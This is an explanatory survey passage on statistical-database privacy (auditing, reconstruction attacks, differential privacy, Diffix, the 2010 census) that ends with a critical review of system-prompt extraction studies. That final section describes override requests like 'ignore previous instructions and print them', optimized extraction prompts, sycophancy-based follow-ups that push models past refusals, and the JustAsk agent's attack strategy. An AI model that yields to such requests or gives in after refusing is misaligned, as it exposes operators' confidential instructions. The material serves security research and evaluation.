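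The row test for sums of real numbers is already simulatable, because it uses the list of people in each query and not their salaries, so a user could run it too. Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that a simulatable auditor can also handle queries about maximums, if the aim is to stop users from learning an exact value. Suppose the larger of the first two people's values is 9, and the user asks for the larger of the first and third people's values. If the answer were 4, the first person would have at most 4, so the 9 would have to belong to the second. The auditor must therefore refuse the question even if the true answer is something else.

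When values have known limits, as in the example with a range of 0 to 100, blocking exact disclosure is not enough. For sums, Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore required that the probability of a person's value lying in a given small range be similar before and after the answers. They proved that a simulatable auditor can meet this standard too. The total for two people will usually fail, since a sum of 50 rules out every value above 50, while a total for thousands of people usually reveals much less about any one of them.

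The auditor in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) calculates everything that each refusal reveals and takes it into account when deciding on later queries. In the example with the range of 0 to 100, this would stop the auditor from giving the sum of 50. But it can't undo what a refusal has already revealed. To protect the three fives, the auditor would still have to refuse in some harmless cases.

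How much auditing restricts honest users depends heavily on the size of the database. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that an auditor of sums on a large database needs to refuse few queries. The row test suggests why. In a database of n people, n independent sums would determine every value, so the auditor can release at most n − 1. After that, it can release only totals that users could calculate for themselves. The staff table allows at most 11 independent answers, while a census of a million people allows up to 999,999. These limits apply for the whole life of the database.

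### A model that declines to discuss a topic

A language model can leak through refusals in the same way. Suppose the online shop also has 20 physical stores and plans to close the one in Denver. The assistant's hidden instructions are not to discuss the Denver closure. A user asks about each store. For 19 of them the assistant says it knows of no plans to close them, and for Denver it says it can't discuss the matter. Each reply is reasonable by itself, and none mentions the instructions, but the user now knows which store is closing.

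A simulatable rule would ignore the contents of the hidden text. The assistant would decline to say whether any of the 20 stores is going to close. A user could predict those refusals without knowing anything about Denver, so they would reveal nothing about it. However, customers of the other 19 stores would be denied a truthful and harmless answer. The assistant could avoid the extra refusals by saying that it knows of no plans for Denver either, but this would be a lie, and customers would find out when the store closed.

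The shop needs the rule in place before it has a closure to hide, because regular customers will notice if the assistant starts declining such questions only afterward. The refusals must also look alike, since a curt refusal about Denver and a chatty one about Boulder would still give the secret away.

An operator could build such a rule by having a separate program, which sees the conversation but not the hidden instructions, decide which questions to decline. The main model could still undermine this by declining a question the program allowed, because it has read the instructions. To prevent that, the operator would have to keep the Denver plan out of the model's context or find a way to stop the model from adding refusals. Keeping the plan out is simpler if the assistant never needs it to answer customers.

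Predictable refusals can't protect text that the assistant has to apply. The refund limit affects the decision on each claim, and the user who found it by halving the range was never refused an answer. An auditor could track that attack precisely. After the assistant's first three answers, the limit must be between $129 and $256, which leaves 128 possibilities. To avoid ruling out any of these, the assistant would have to withhold a decision on every claim from $130 to $256, so a customer with a broken $140 kettle would get no answer.

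### Auditing a conversation

The refund limit is unusually easy to audit because it is one number and the assistant's decision has only two outcomes. Auditing an open conversation is probably much harder than auditing sums, though this is only an argument. Kleinberg and colleagues' result concerns counts, and neither it nor the work on simulatable auditors measures how hard ordinary conversation is to audit.

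An auditor of sums can compute exactly what each answer reveals, because the answer is an equation about a known list of values. To compute what a model's sentence reveals, the auditor would need to estimate how likely the model was to write it under each possible hidden text, and there are far too many possible texts to list. Since almost any answer may reveal something about the hidden text, an auditor that refused whenever anything leaked would refuse nearly everything. It would need a reliable way to measure leakage and a threshold for how much to allow.

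Rewording also makes a language model harder to audit. In a database, two descriptions of the same group have the same row, so the auditor recognizes them as one query. A user of a language model can seek the same fact through a direct question, a comparison, a translation or a short story. The auditor would have to judge whether these requests concern the same fact, and a model making that judgment can be wrong.

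Research on database languages gives some support to this argument. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has a strict grammar and a defined result for every query, unlike a conversation in English. Even so, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, had to consider several definitions of a suspicious set of queries, which differ in what they guarantee to detect and in how practical they are to check.

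An operator can make the problem easier by limiting what the assistant can say. If the shop's assistant could only report an order's status using one of five fixed replies, an auditor could work out in advance what each reply reveals. But customers would lose most of what makes a language model more useful than a web form.

### Several accounts

An auditor that keeps a separate history for each user can't detect an attack split among several users. If two users each ask for one of the two totals that together reveal Dodd's salary, each history contains a single harmless row, but the users can combine their answers. In the online shop, one person with ten accounts could ask one question from each and still find the refund limit.

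The auditor can prevent this by keeping a single query history for all users, so that the limit of n − 1 independent answers applies to everyone together. If one user gets eleven independent totals from the staff table, no one else can get another. A malicious user could use up the limit deliberately to make the database useless.

A shared history also makes refusals informative again. Users can predict a refusal only if they know all the earlier queries and answers, most of which now come from other users. Someone whose first question is refused can infer that somebody else has asked a related one. With sums of real numbers, the refusal reveals only what others asked about, because the row test doesn't use the values. With maximums, the decision can also depend on the answers others received, so a refusal may reveal something about the data too. The operator could make refusals predictable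 again by publishing the whole history, but then every user would see the answers that others had requested privately.

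## Noisy answers, database reconstruction and differential privacy, 2003–2025

An auditor answers exactly or refuses, but a curator, meaning whoever runs the database, can instead make every answer slightly wrong, as Denning did with random samples. In *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, Dwork and Yekhanin (2008) recall that many statisticians hoped to process a database once and then let anyone get fairly accurate answers to any question without endangering privacy. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this is impossible, whatever kind of error the curator adds.

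In their model, the database holds one secret bit for each of n people. For the online shop, the bit could record whether the customer has complained. The attacker already knows who the customers are. In each query, the attacker picks a group of customers and asks how many of them complained. The curator's answer may be off by up to αn, where α is a fraction. With 100 customers and α = 0.05, every answer is within 5 of the true count.

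### Asking about every group

In the first attack, the attacker asks about every possible group of customers, which takes 2ⁿ queries. The attacker then searches for a complete list of bits whose count for each group is within αn of the curator's answer. At least one such list exists, because the true one meets this condition. The attacker may find a different list, but it can't differ much from the true one. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the proof.

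Let A be the customers who complained but whom the attacker's list marks as not having complained. The attacker doesn't know who is in A, but asked about every group of customers, including A. The true number of complaints in A is the size of A, and the number according to the list is 0. Both are within αn of the curator's answer, so they differ by at most 2αn, and A has at most 2αn members. Let B be the customers who did not complain but whom the list marks as having complained. The true count for B is 0 and the list's count is the size of B, so B also has at most 2αn members. The list is wrong only about the customers in A and B, so it has at most 4αn errors.

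With 100 customers and errors of up to 5, the attacker is therefore right about at least 80 customers. The proof doesn't depend on how the curator chose the errors, so it applies to rounding, random noise and any other scheme that keeps them within αn. The guarantee weakens as α grows, and at α = 1/8 it covers only half the bits, which the attacker could expect to get right by flipping coins.

Nobody could carry out this attack on 100 customers, because it needs about 10³⁰ queries. But it does rule out the procedure statisticians had hoped for, which was to publish a table from which anyone could work out every count to within a few percent. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that such a table would contain the answers to all 2ⁿ queries the attack needs. A curator therefore has to choose which questions to answer accurately.

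### Fewer queries and smaller errors

Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical, but it needs more accurate answers than the first. The attacker forms random groups, giving each customer an even chance of being included, and asks about each group. The number of groups needed is roughly proportional to n, though the original proof used somewhat more, on the order of n log² n.

The attacker represents each customer's bit as an unknown number between 0 and 1, which avoids trying every list of bits. Each answer limits the sum of some of these numbers to a range. Linear programming, a standard technique for such problems, quickly finds numbers that satisfy all the limits. The attacker then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

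This works when the errors are well below √n. Suppose a guess is wrong about m customers, marking some as complainers who are not and missing others who are. A random group contains about half of these m people. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel in the group's count, but they typically leave a discrepancy on the order of √m, like the gap between heads and tails in m coin flips. If that discrepancy is much larger than the curator's errors, the guess will be inconsistent with some of the answers and can be ruled out. The remaining guesses are therefore wrong about a number of people on the order of the squared error.

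In a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100. If the errors are no larger than 5, the attacker can recover nearly everyone's bit. If they reach 100, which is only 1% of the database, the squared error is 10,000, equal to the number of people, and the bound no longer guarantees any recovery.

Dwork and Yekhanin later replaced the random groups with n carefully chosen ones, which made the attack certain to succeed and much faster to compute. The survey by Dwork and colleagues gives a version with two queries per person, in which the number of wrong bits is at most 16 times the square of the largest error in any answer. If every answer about the 10,000 people is within 5 of the truth, the attacker gets at most 400 of their bits wrong.

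A curator can't prevent reconstruction by making a few answers wildly wrong. Dwork and Yekhanin report an earlier result for a related kind of query, in which linear programming still succeeds if a little over 76% of the answers are accurate. A much slower attack works if slightly more than half are accurate.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* notes that an attacker doesn't have to list people by name, because ordinary questions, such as how many people have blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, can be varied enough to replace the random groups. But some kinds of question can't replace them. A histogram, for example, puts each person in only one category, and a curator can publish one safely with errors far below √n.

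### When reconstruction fails

Errors above √n stop the second attack, but people can still lose their privacy. Suppose the shop deletes a random half of its customers from the database and answers every query by doubling the count among those who remain. In a large database, this keeps the errors within 5% for an enormous number of queries. If complaints are as unpredictable as coin flips, an attacker who learns every remaining bit still has to guess the deleted ones, and on average gets only about 75% of all the bits right. The scheme therefore prevents an accurate reconstruction of the whole database, even though it can reveal everything about half the customers.

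An attacker may also simply want to know whether a particular person is in the database. Dwork and colleagues call this *tracing*, and describe how Homer and colleagues did it in 2008 with genetic studies. The studies' published results included how common many genetic variants were among participants. Homer and colleagues compared a person's DNA with these figures and with those for the general population. A participant's DNA tended to be slightly closer to the study's figures, and this tendency became clear over many variants. Knowing that someone was in a study of patients with a disease can reveal that they have it. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, changed their rules on access to such statistics in response to the work.

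### Differential privacy

Blocking one attack leaves others open, so in 2006 Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. This guarantee, *differential privacy*, limits how much any one person's record can affect what the curator releases.

Two databases are *neighbors* if one can be turned into the other by changing a single person's record. Let M be a procedure that takes a database and produces an output with some randomness. As Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, state the definition, M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

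Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*. At ε = 0 the output can't depend on the data. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one customer's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

For a count, the usual way to achieve this is the *Laplace mechanism*. Changing one record changes a count by at most 1. The curator adds to the true count a random number x drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose density is (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), so larger errors are exponentially less likely. Suppose the true count is 412 in one database and 411 in its neighbor. The densities of a reported value y are then proportional to e^(−ε|y − 412|) and e^(−ε|y − 411|). The distances from y to 411 and to 412 differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which satisfies the definition.

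At ε = 0.1, the noise changes the count by 10 on average and by less than 30 in 95% of cases. This hardly matters if 412 of the shop's 10,000 customers have complained. But if the count covers only the 41 customers in Denver, one of whom has complained, the noise makes it useless. This is necessary because an accurate count for such a small group would reveal too much about its members.

Totals need more noise, because one record can change them more. If the shop counts at most $150 per customer toward a refund total, the average error at ε = 0.1 is $1,500. The regional manager who subtracted two Denver totals to find an $85 refund would learn almost nothing about it from noisy totals.

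Differential privacy limits the added risk people face from being in a database, but still lets researchers learn general facts. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that someone smokes can then infer that they are at higher risk, but could have drawn the same conclusion if that person had not taken part in the study.

The definition covers every pair of neighbors, including databases very different from the real one. In 2017, Soria-Comas and colleagues proposed *individual differential privacy*, which requires only that the real database be hard to tell from its own neighbors. The curator can then add less noise whenever no single change to the real data would affect the answer much. But the amount of noise then depends on the secret data, as an auditor's refusals can. Protivash and colleagues exploited this with queries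 that could rebuild any database of more than two people, for any ε above 0, while the method's own accounting showed almost no loss of privacy.

### The cost of many answers

If a curator answers the same query repeatedly with fresh noise, an attacker can average the answers to remove most of the noise. Differential privacy limits the total privacy loss but doesn't prevent this averaging. Under *basic composition*, the privacy budgets of separate answers add up. Each answer can change the probability ratio by a factor of at most e^ε, so k answers can change it by at most e^(kε). A thousand answers at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of 100.

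That sum assumes that every answer points in the same direction as strongly as possible. In fact, random noise makes some answers misleading, and these partly cancel the others. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the *advanced composition* rule. It allows a small exception δ (delta), so that the guarantee becomes

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε′) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

For k answers that each cost ε, the total budget is

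ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 16.6 and the second is 10.5, so the total is about 27.

The budget limits what an attacker can conclude. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's record and thinks it equally likely that Ann did or did not complain. An answer at ε = 0.1 can multiply those odds by at most 1.105, which raises the attacker's confidence from 50% to at most 52.5%. A total budget of 1 can multiply the odds by at most 2.7, which raises confidence to at most 73%. For a total budget of 27, the maximum factor is in the hundreds of billions, and for 100 it has 44 digits. The advanced rule gives a much smaller total, but neither total rules out near certainty about Ann.

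These are upper limits, so a real attack may do less well. If the thousand answers are all noisy versions of the same count, an attacker can tell 411 from 412 about 87% of the time by averaging them, and about 94% of the time with the best statistical test. Still, few people would consider a secret safe if an attacker could guess it this often.

To keep the total privacy loss at 1 over a thousand answers, the curator must add noise that changes each count by an average of 1,000 under the basic composition rule, or about 172 under the advanced one. An error of 172 is negligible in a national census, but in a database of 10,000 people it is 1.7%, which is above the √n level (here 100) at which the efficient reconstruction attack stops working.

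Both rules hold even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The curator also doesn't have to work out what the answers reveal in combination, the task that made auditing so hard for yes-or-no data. If every answer uses a fixed amount of the budget, when the budget runs out depends only on the number of questions, so refusing further questions reveals nothing about the records. But the curator must eventually stop answering, and must count all users' questions against one budget, just as an auditor needs one shared history.

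### Diffix and its fixed noise

The startup Aircloak tried to avoid this limit with Diffix, a commercial system that stood between analysts and a database. Diffix offered unlimited queries with little noise, and Aircloak advertised the results as anonymous under European privacy law. The system relied on specific defenses against known attacks, such as suppressing very small counts and banning many query features, and was not differentially private.

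Diffix's main defense against averaging was to fix the noise, so that an analyst who repeated a question got the same noisy answer. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), in which the designers describe one version, explains that each condition in a query, such as "age is 37", contributed two random numbers. The first, the *static* noise, was determined by the text of the condition. The second, the *dynamic* noise, also depended on which people matched the whole query, so that subtracting the answers for two slightly different groups would leave some noise behind.

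*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed that the dynamic noise can itself reveal information. In its example, an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in his ZIP code and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the ZIP code do not have HIV, then repeats the query without 37-year-olds. If Bob has HIV, neither query counts him, so both cover exactly the same people. The noise from the conditions they share is then identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If Bob doesn't have HIV, only the first query counts him, so the dynamic noise differs and doesn't cancel.

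One subtraction is weak evidence, and repeating the two questions gives the same result, so the attacker rewords them by adding a condition that everyone in both groups already meets. The groups stay the same, but Diffix adds new noise because the text is new. If Bob has HIV, the new noise is the same in both answers and cancels, so the difference stays the same apart from rounding. If he doesn't, the difference changes each time the added condition changes. Ten versions were enough for an accuracy above 93%.

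On four real datasets, this attack worked on at least 93% of people and was right between 93.3% and 97.1% of the time, with a median of 304 queries per person. A version that used at most 32 queries was right 91.7% of the time but could target only 55.4% of people. Denning's random samples had the same weakness. A program can easily recognize repeated text, but recognizing every way to describe the same group is much harder.

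Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, used the second Dinur–Nissim attack on Diffix. Aircloak had offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks and given researchers access to test databases. Cohen and Nissim targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank and tried to learn whether each loan had a particular status.

The difficulty was choosing random groups. Listing a group's members one by one would add noise for each person, and in a group of about n/2 people the total noise would reach around √n, enough to stop the attack. Cohen and Nissim instead used a single condition that did arithmetic on each client's identification number and checked one digit of the result. This selected an effectively random group, and they changed the constants in the formula to produce 3,500 different groups.

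They attacked four sets of between 73 and 142 clients. The typical error in the answers was 4, less than half the square root of the number of clients even in the smallest set. Linear programming recovered the status of all 455 loans in the four sets. Simulations suggested that they had used more queries than necessary. With 100 clients and the same noise, about 1,150 queries gave an average accuracy above 95%, and each calculation took less than four seconds on a laptop.

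Aircloak responded by banning arithmetic on columns that identify individuals. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020) describes how Dick, Joseph and Schutzman got around the ban in a database of taxi rides. They used the pickup latitude, which Diffix did not classify as identifying but whose last digits were effectively random. They inferred with over 95% accuracy whether passengers had paid in cash or by card. By attacking one digit at a time, they also recovered about 90% of the Social Security numbers in a column.

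Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions. A later design, *Diffix Elm* (2022), doesn't let analysts specify which people an answer includes, but its documentation still analyzes a version of the attack that uses randomly assigned characters in text identifiers. Each ban blocked a known way to form random groups, but none limited the total information in an unlimited number of accurate answers. According to the reconstruction theorems, a curator has to limit that total.

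### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested its own published data. For the 2010 census, it had swapped some households between locations and then published more than 150 billion statistics, many about single census blocks, which can have just one resident. The Bureau treated the individual records as confidential even after swapping, but assumed that the tables built from them were safe.

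In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues used 34 sets of tables to rebuild a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308,745,538 people counted. They treated every published number as an equation and had a computer find whole-number solutions.

The tables for one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, show how database reconstruction works. One table lists one man aged 67 to 69. Another, restricted to White residents, also lists one man in that age range, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. A neighbor who knows the man's age can therefore tell how the census records his race and ethnicity. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables.

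The same was true of 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents. Anyone can confirm this from the published tables by having a computer search for a second solution and finding none. The rebuilt records for these blocks are certain to match the Bureau's swapped file, with age given as one of 38 groups, but because of the swapping they may still differ from what a person reported.

When the Bureau compared the rebuilt records with the original, unswapped ones, 46.6% matched in every respect, including exact age, and 91.9% matched when ages were grouped. The exact-age figure is lower mainly because most block tables give age only in ranges, such as 30 to 34.

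### Could guessing do as well?

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had not calculated how many matches to expect by chance. An earlier account of the experiment had reported a match rate of 46.48%. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks filled with people of random age and sex, and found that a randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched somebody on a block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying these figures gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result.

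They also noted that the Bureau's match rate rose with block size, even though reconstruction should work best on small blocks and chance matches are more likely on large ones. When the Bureau experimentally swapped half of all households, the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%, which again suggested that most matches were accidental. They added that an intruder could not tell which records were correct, and that the census collects little sensitive information.

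Abowd and colleagues (2025) give the Bureau's fullest reply in the final version of its study, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. They argue that Ruggles and Van Riper's method inflates the number of chance matches because it lets several invented people match the same real person. The Bureau's method uses each real record only once. With that method and ages grouped, swapping half the households reduces the match rate from about 92% to 63%.

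The comparison also changes on blocks with fewer than ten people, where 74.0% of the rebuilt records match the original ones when ages are in groups. The Bureau's confidential swapped file matches them at the same rate, so the remaining errors there come from swapping, not reconstruction. For the 97 million people on blocks with a unique solution, an intruder *can* tell that the rebuilt records match the swapped file.

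But the final study also confirms part of the objection. It simulated an attacker who knows people's names, addresses, sexes and ages, and uses the rebuilt records to infer their race and ethnicity. It compared this attack with two ways of guessing from the makeup of the block. The table shows how often each method was right when the attacker's information was as good as the census's own. The last column covers people on blocks with a unique solution who are the only one of their sex and age group on the block and whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one there.

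| Method | Everyone | Distinctive people on uniquely solved blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's makeup | 66.3% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, the attack barely beats a simple guess. With the less accurate commercial data that an attacker could have bought in 2010, it does worse than guessing, at 41.2% against 45.9%. The Bureau's case therefore rests on the group in the last column, which has about 3.4 million people. The attack linked 2.4 million of them to a rebuilt record. Guessing fails for these people because they differ from their neighbors, so the attacker must be using their own census responses.

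Abowd and colleagues argue that this is the right test of confidentiality. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White, so anyone can guess a resident's race with that much confidence, even if the resident never answered the census. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* objects that an attacker can infer race and ethnicity with better precision even from data protected by the Bureau's new system. Under the Bureau's test, such inferences are harmless if they would be just as accurate without the person's own record.

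This counters the claim that the reconstruction was no better than chance, at least for people who stand out on their block. It doesn't show how much harm reconstruction would cause, since race and ethnicity are often easy to learn in other ways. Abowd and colleagues point out that other census tables cover more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted, but they did not try to reconstruct those records.

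For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to a system based on differential privacy. When the researchers applied it to the 2010 data, the attack was right about only 21.8% of the distinctive people in the table's last column, close to what proportional guessing achieved. When half of all households were swapped instead, the attack was still right 77.9% of the time.

The new system also made the data for small areas less accurate. On blocks with fewer than ten people, only 8% of the records rebuilt from its output matched the originals, compared with 76% on blocks with at least 1,000. Ruggles and Van Riper had warned that the added error would make census data much less useful for social, economic and health research. The Bureau judged the new data still accurate enough for drawing voting districts, which combine many blocks.

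## How often models give up hidden prompts when asked, 2022–2026

Someone attacking a language model can start by asking for the secret, while someone attacking a database has to calculate it from answers that don't state it. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tried asking for 35 prompts taken from OpenAI's page of example applications for GPT-3. A request to ignore the earlier instructions and print them worked 2.9% of the time. Presenting the request as a spelling check raised the rate to 12.1%, and adding one word to that version raised it to 23.6%.

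### Longer lists of requests

Zhang and colleagues wrote five requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them 100 times. To save money, they used only the best 15 against GPT-4. They tested 11 models with prompts from three collections, and counted a guess as correct if it contained 90% of the prompt's tokens in order. The attack recovered an average of 68% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat mark where the developer's text ends and the user's begins, but they leaked about as much as models without such marks.

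Zhang and colleagues trained their checker, the small model that compares replies to spot invented prompts, on 16,000 replies from services whose prompts they knew. For most models, more than 90% of the new guesses that the checker scored at 90% confidence or higher were right. Every service in these tests had a hidden prompt, so the figure doesn't show how the checker would treat replies from a model without one.

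In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used a program to write the requests. They gave an open model prompts they knew and calculated how likely it was to repeat each one after a given request. The program then swapped tokens in the request to raise that probability, first for only the opening words of the prompts and then for increasingly long stretches.

They tried the resulting requests on 50 applications on Poe, a platform where developers build chatbots on other companies' models. More than half of the developers on Poe hide their prompts, but the developers of these 50 had published theirs, so the researchers could check the results. One request recovered 42% of the prompts exactly, apart from punctuation. With four requests, the program compared the replies and kept the longest text that two of them shared, which raised the rate to 68%.

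In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps to tell a model to keep its prompt secret. They collected the prompts of 197 custom chatbots built on ChatGPT and gave them to seven models. They tried 42 requests of 14 types, first with no protection and then with each of 14 confidentiality instructions, many of them copied from real applications. A request succeeded if the reply contained more than 80% of the prompt by ROUGE-L, the measure based on words shared in the same order. The table shows the success rate of the best single request. The last column gives the average over the 14 instructions.

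| Model | No instruction | With an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 99% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 (three versions) | 84–94% | 26–61% |
| Gemini Pro | 95% | 60% |
| Llama-2-70B | 95% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94% | 92% |

The same sentences that almost completely protected GPT-4 did very little for Llama-2 and Mixtral. Combining several types of request in one message helped the attacker against some models, raising the success rate from 26% to 53% for one version of GPT-3.5 but only to 5% for GPT-4. An attacker who can send all 42 requests needs only one to work, so the risk from such an attacker is higher than these figures suggest.

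Replying to a refusal can also get a model to reveal its hidden prompt. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested ten models with a second message that exploited their tendency to give in to users, and the average attack success rate rose from 17.7% to 86.2%.

The attackers in all these tests followed a script, but in a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, people could adapt their attacks. Teams put a secret string in a model's system prompt, built defenses around it, and then attacked one another's defenses in more than 137,000 conversations. Every defense was broken at least once. A defense that rarely fails may still discourage most attackers, but it isn't enough for a secret like a discount code, which becomes useless after a single leak.

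### JustAsk

By 2026 an attacker could give the whole job to an AI agent. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built one called JustAsk. It has 14 techniques that take a single message, such as role play, translation and false claims of authority, and 14 that build up to the request over several messages. Before each attempt it gives every technique the score

r + √2 × √(ln N / n),

where r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has used it, and N is the total number of attempts. It then uses the technique with the highest score. Suppose that after ten attempts, role play has worked four times out of eight and translation has failed twice out of two. Role play scores 1.26 and translation 1.52, so the agent tries translation again, because two failures are weak evidence against it.

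In January 2026, researchers ran JustAsk on 41 commercial models, including GPT-5.2-codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with up to 20 attempts on each. They didn't know most of the models' true prompts, so they judged success by whether the answers agreed. They converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the similarity between answers to the same technique used twice and between answers to different techniques. They counted an extraction as successful if these two similarities averaged at least 0.7.

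JustAsk succeeded on all 41 models. It needed only one attempt for 85% of them, so its method of choosing techniques rarely mattered. But the result depends heavily on the threshold, with the success rate falling from 90% at 0.75 to 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85.

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the recovered texts by quality. Only one (2%), from xAI's Grok, was verbatim. Another 29% were detailed paraphrases with specific rules, and the remaining 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general commitments to be helpful, honest and harmless. The success rate would therefore be at most 2% by the exact-match standard that Hui and colleagues used on Poe.

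### Agreement without a hidden prompt

Developers train models to describe themselves, so a model can answer questions about its principles even if it has no system prompt. Its answers will probably agree with one another because they come from the same training. In the test of 41 models, the researchers did not supply the prompts that JustAsk tried to extract. A prompt existed only if the developer or hosting service had added one, which an outsider usually can't check.

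Several of JustAsk's successes look like descriptions the models learned in training rather than hidden prompts. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, and six of them never named the right one. JustAsk counts StepFun's Step3 as a success, with an agreement score of 0.77, but the model identified itself as a DeepSeek model under three techniques, as an OpenAI model under another, and as StepFun's own under only one. A company is unlikely to write a prompt telling its model that a competitor made it, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the confusion to training on other models' output.

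Claude Opus 4.5 at first described its principles but denied having a document to quote. JustAsk recorded a success three attempts later, although the denial may have been true. With GPT-5.2-codex, the agent worked up to asking for a fictional template over 11 messages. JustAsk notes that the resulting template resembles real system prompts, but a capable model could write such a template without having a prompt to copy.

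The threshold also lets very general statements pass. In the study's worked example, two answers with a similarity of 0.89 both say that an assistant made by "Company Y" is helpful, safe and truthful and refuses harmful or illegal requests. That description would be true of most commercial assistants. Zheng and colleagues found mentions of avoiding harm in 96% of the recovered texts and took this as evidence that the industry's system prompts have converged. But the same pattern would appear if the models had only learned similar descriptions in training.

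According to a caption in the study, the researchers recorded agreement between repeated answers for two models and agreement between techniques for 32, but the table below it gives both scores for all 41 models.

JustAsk recovered real prompts in some cases. The prompt it extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI has published. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, revealed its own instructions after a simple request and then helped extract those of four subordinate agents, 6,973 tokens in total. One of these prompts had a similarity of 0.94 to a copy that other people had recovered from the program's files. For Gemini CLI, a Google tool whose source code is public, the similarity was 0.87. In tests with known prompts, the agreement score had a correlation of 0.94 with the true similarity.

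All these checks used systems that had a prompt, so they show that JustAsk can find one, but not how often it would report success when there was none. Researchers could test this by running some of the study's 23 open-weight models on their own computers with no system prompt. If the answers still agreed at 0.7, the agreement would have to come from training. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement rather than accuracy when the true prompt is unknown, but they did not run this test.

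If a hidden prompt contains a random code, a model that repeats the code must have taken it from the prompt, because it can't have learned the code in training. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini used this method to audit 363 models, and about eight in ten leaked the code at least once. This result is better evidence that models leak hidden prompts than JustAsk's perfect score is.

### Scores against a known prompt

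Zheng and colleagues also tested four models with prompts that the researchers had supplied. The prompts had either no protection, one sentence asking the model not to share them, or about 2,500 characters of warnings that described JustAsk's techniques and gave the model a set refusal to use. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the true prompt.

| Model | No protection | One sentence | Detailed warnings |
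|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The single sentence reduced the average score by 6%, and the detailed warnings reduced it by 18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no defense gave complete protection, since every score stayed above 0.5. That conclusion assumes a score of 0.5 means that something leaked.

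The way the researchers built the prompts makes this doubtful. They took each model's identity and guidelines from text that JustAsk had earlier extracted from that model. If that text was the model's trained-in description of itself, the model could give it without the hidden prompt. The study's sample prompt tells the model to be helpful, safe and honest and to refuse requests for violence, malware and similar material. A model that ignored this prompt and described itself from training would still score well.

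Other studies suggest that generic text can score well on similarity to a hidden prompt. Li and colleagues print several failed attempts to extract the instructions of AppAgent, a program that operates a smartphone. One describes a friendly tool that adapts to new tasks, and another asks for a comparison between a virtual assistant and ChatGPT. Neither contains any distinctive term from the real instructions, but their similarity scores are 0.57 and 0.61. A third such text scores 0.65.

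Hui and colleagues found that Perez and Ribeiro's requests recovered only 2% of prompts exactly on Poe, but the replies had an average similarity of 0.75 to the true prompts. Some of these replies were partial leaks, so a pure guess would score below 0.75 on average.

These studies used different embedding models, so their scores aren't on quite the same scale as JustAsk's. Interpreting the 0.587 would require scoring a generic text against the same four prompts with the same embedding model. Without that comparison, the score could have come from a model that revealed nothing.

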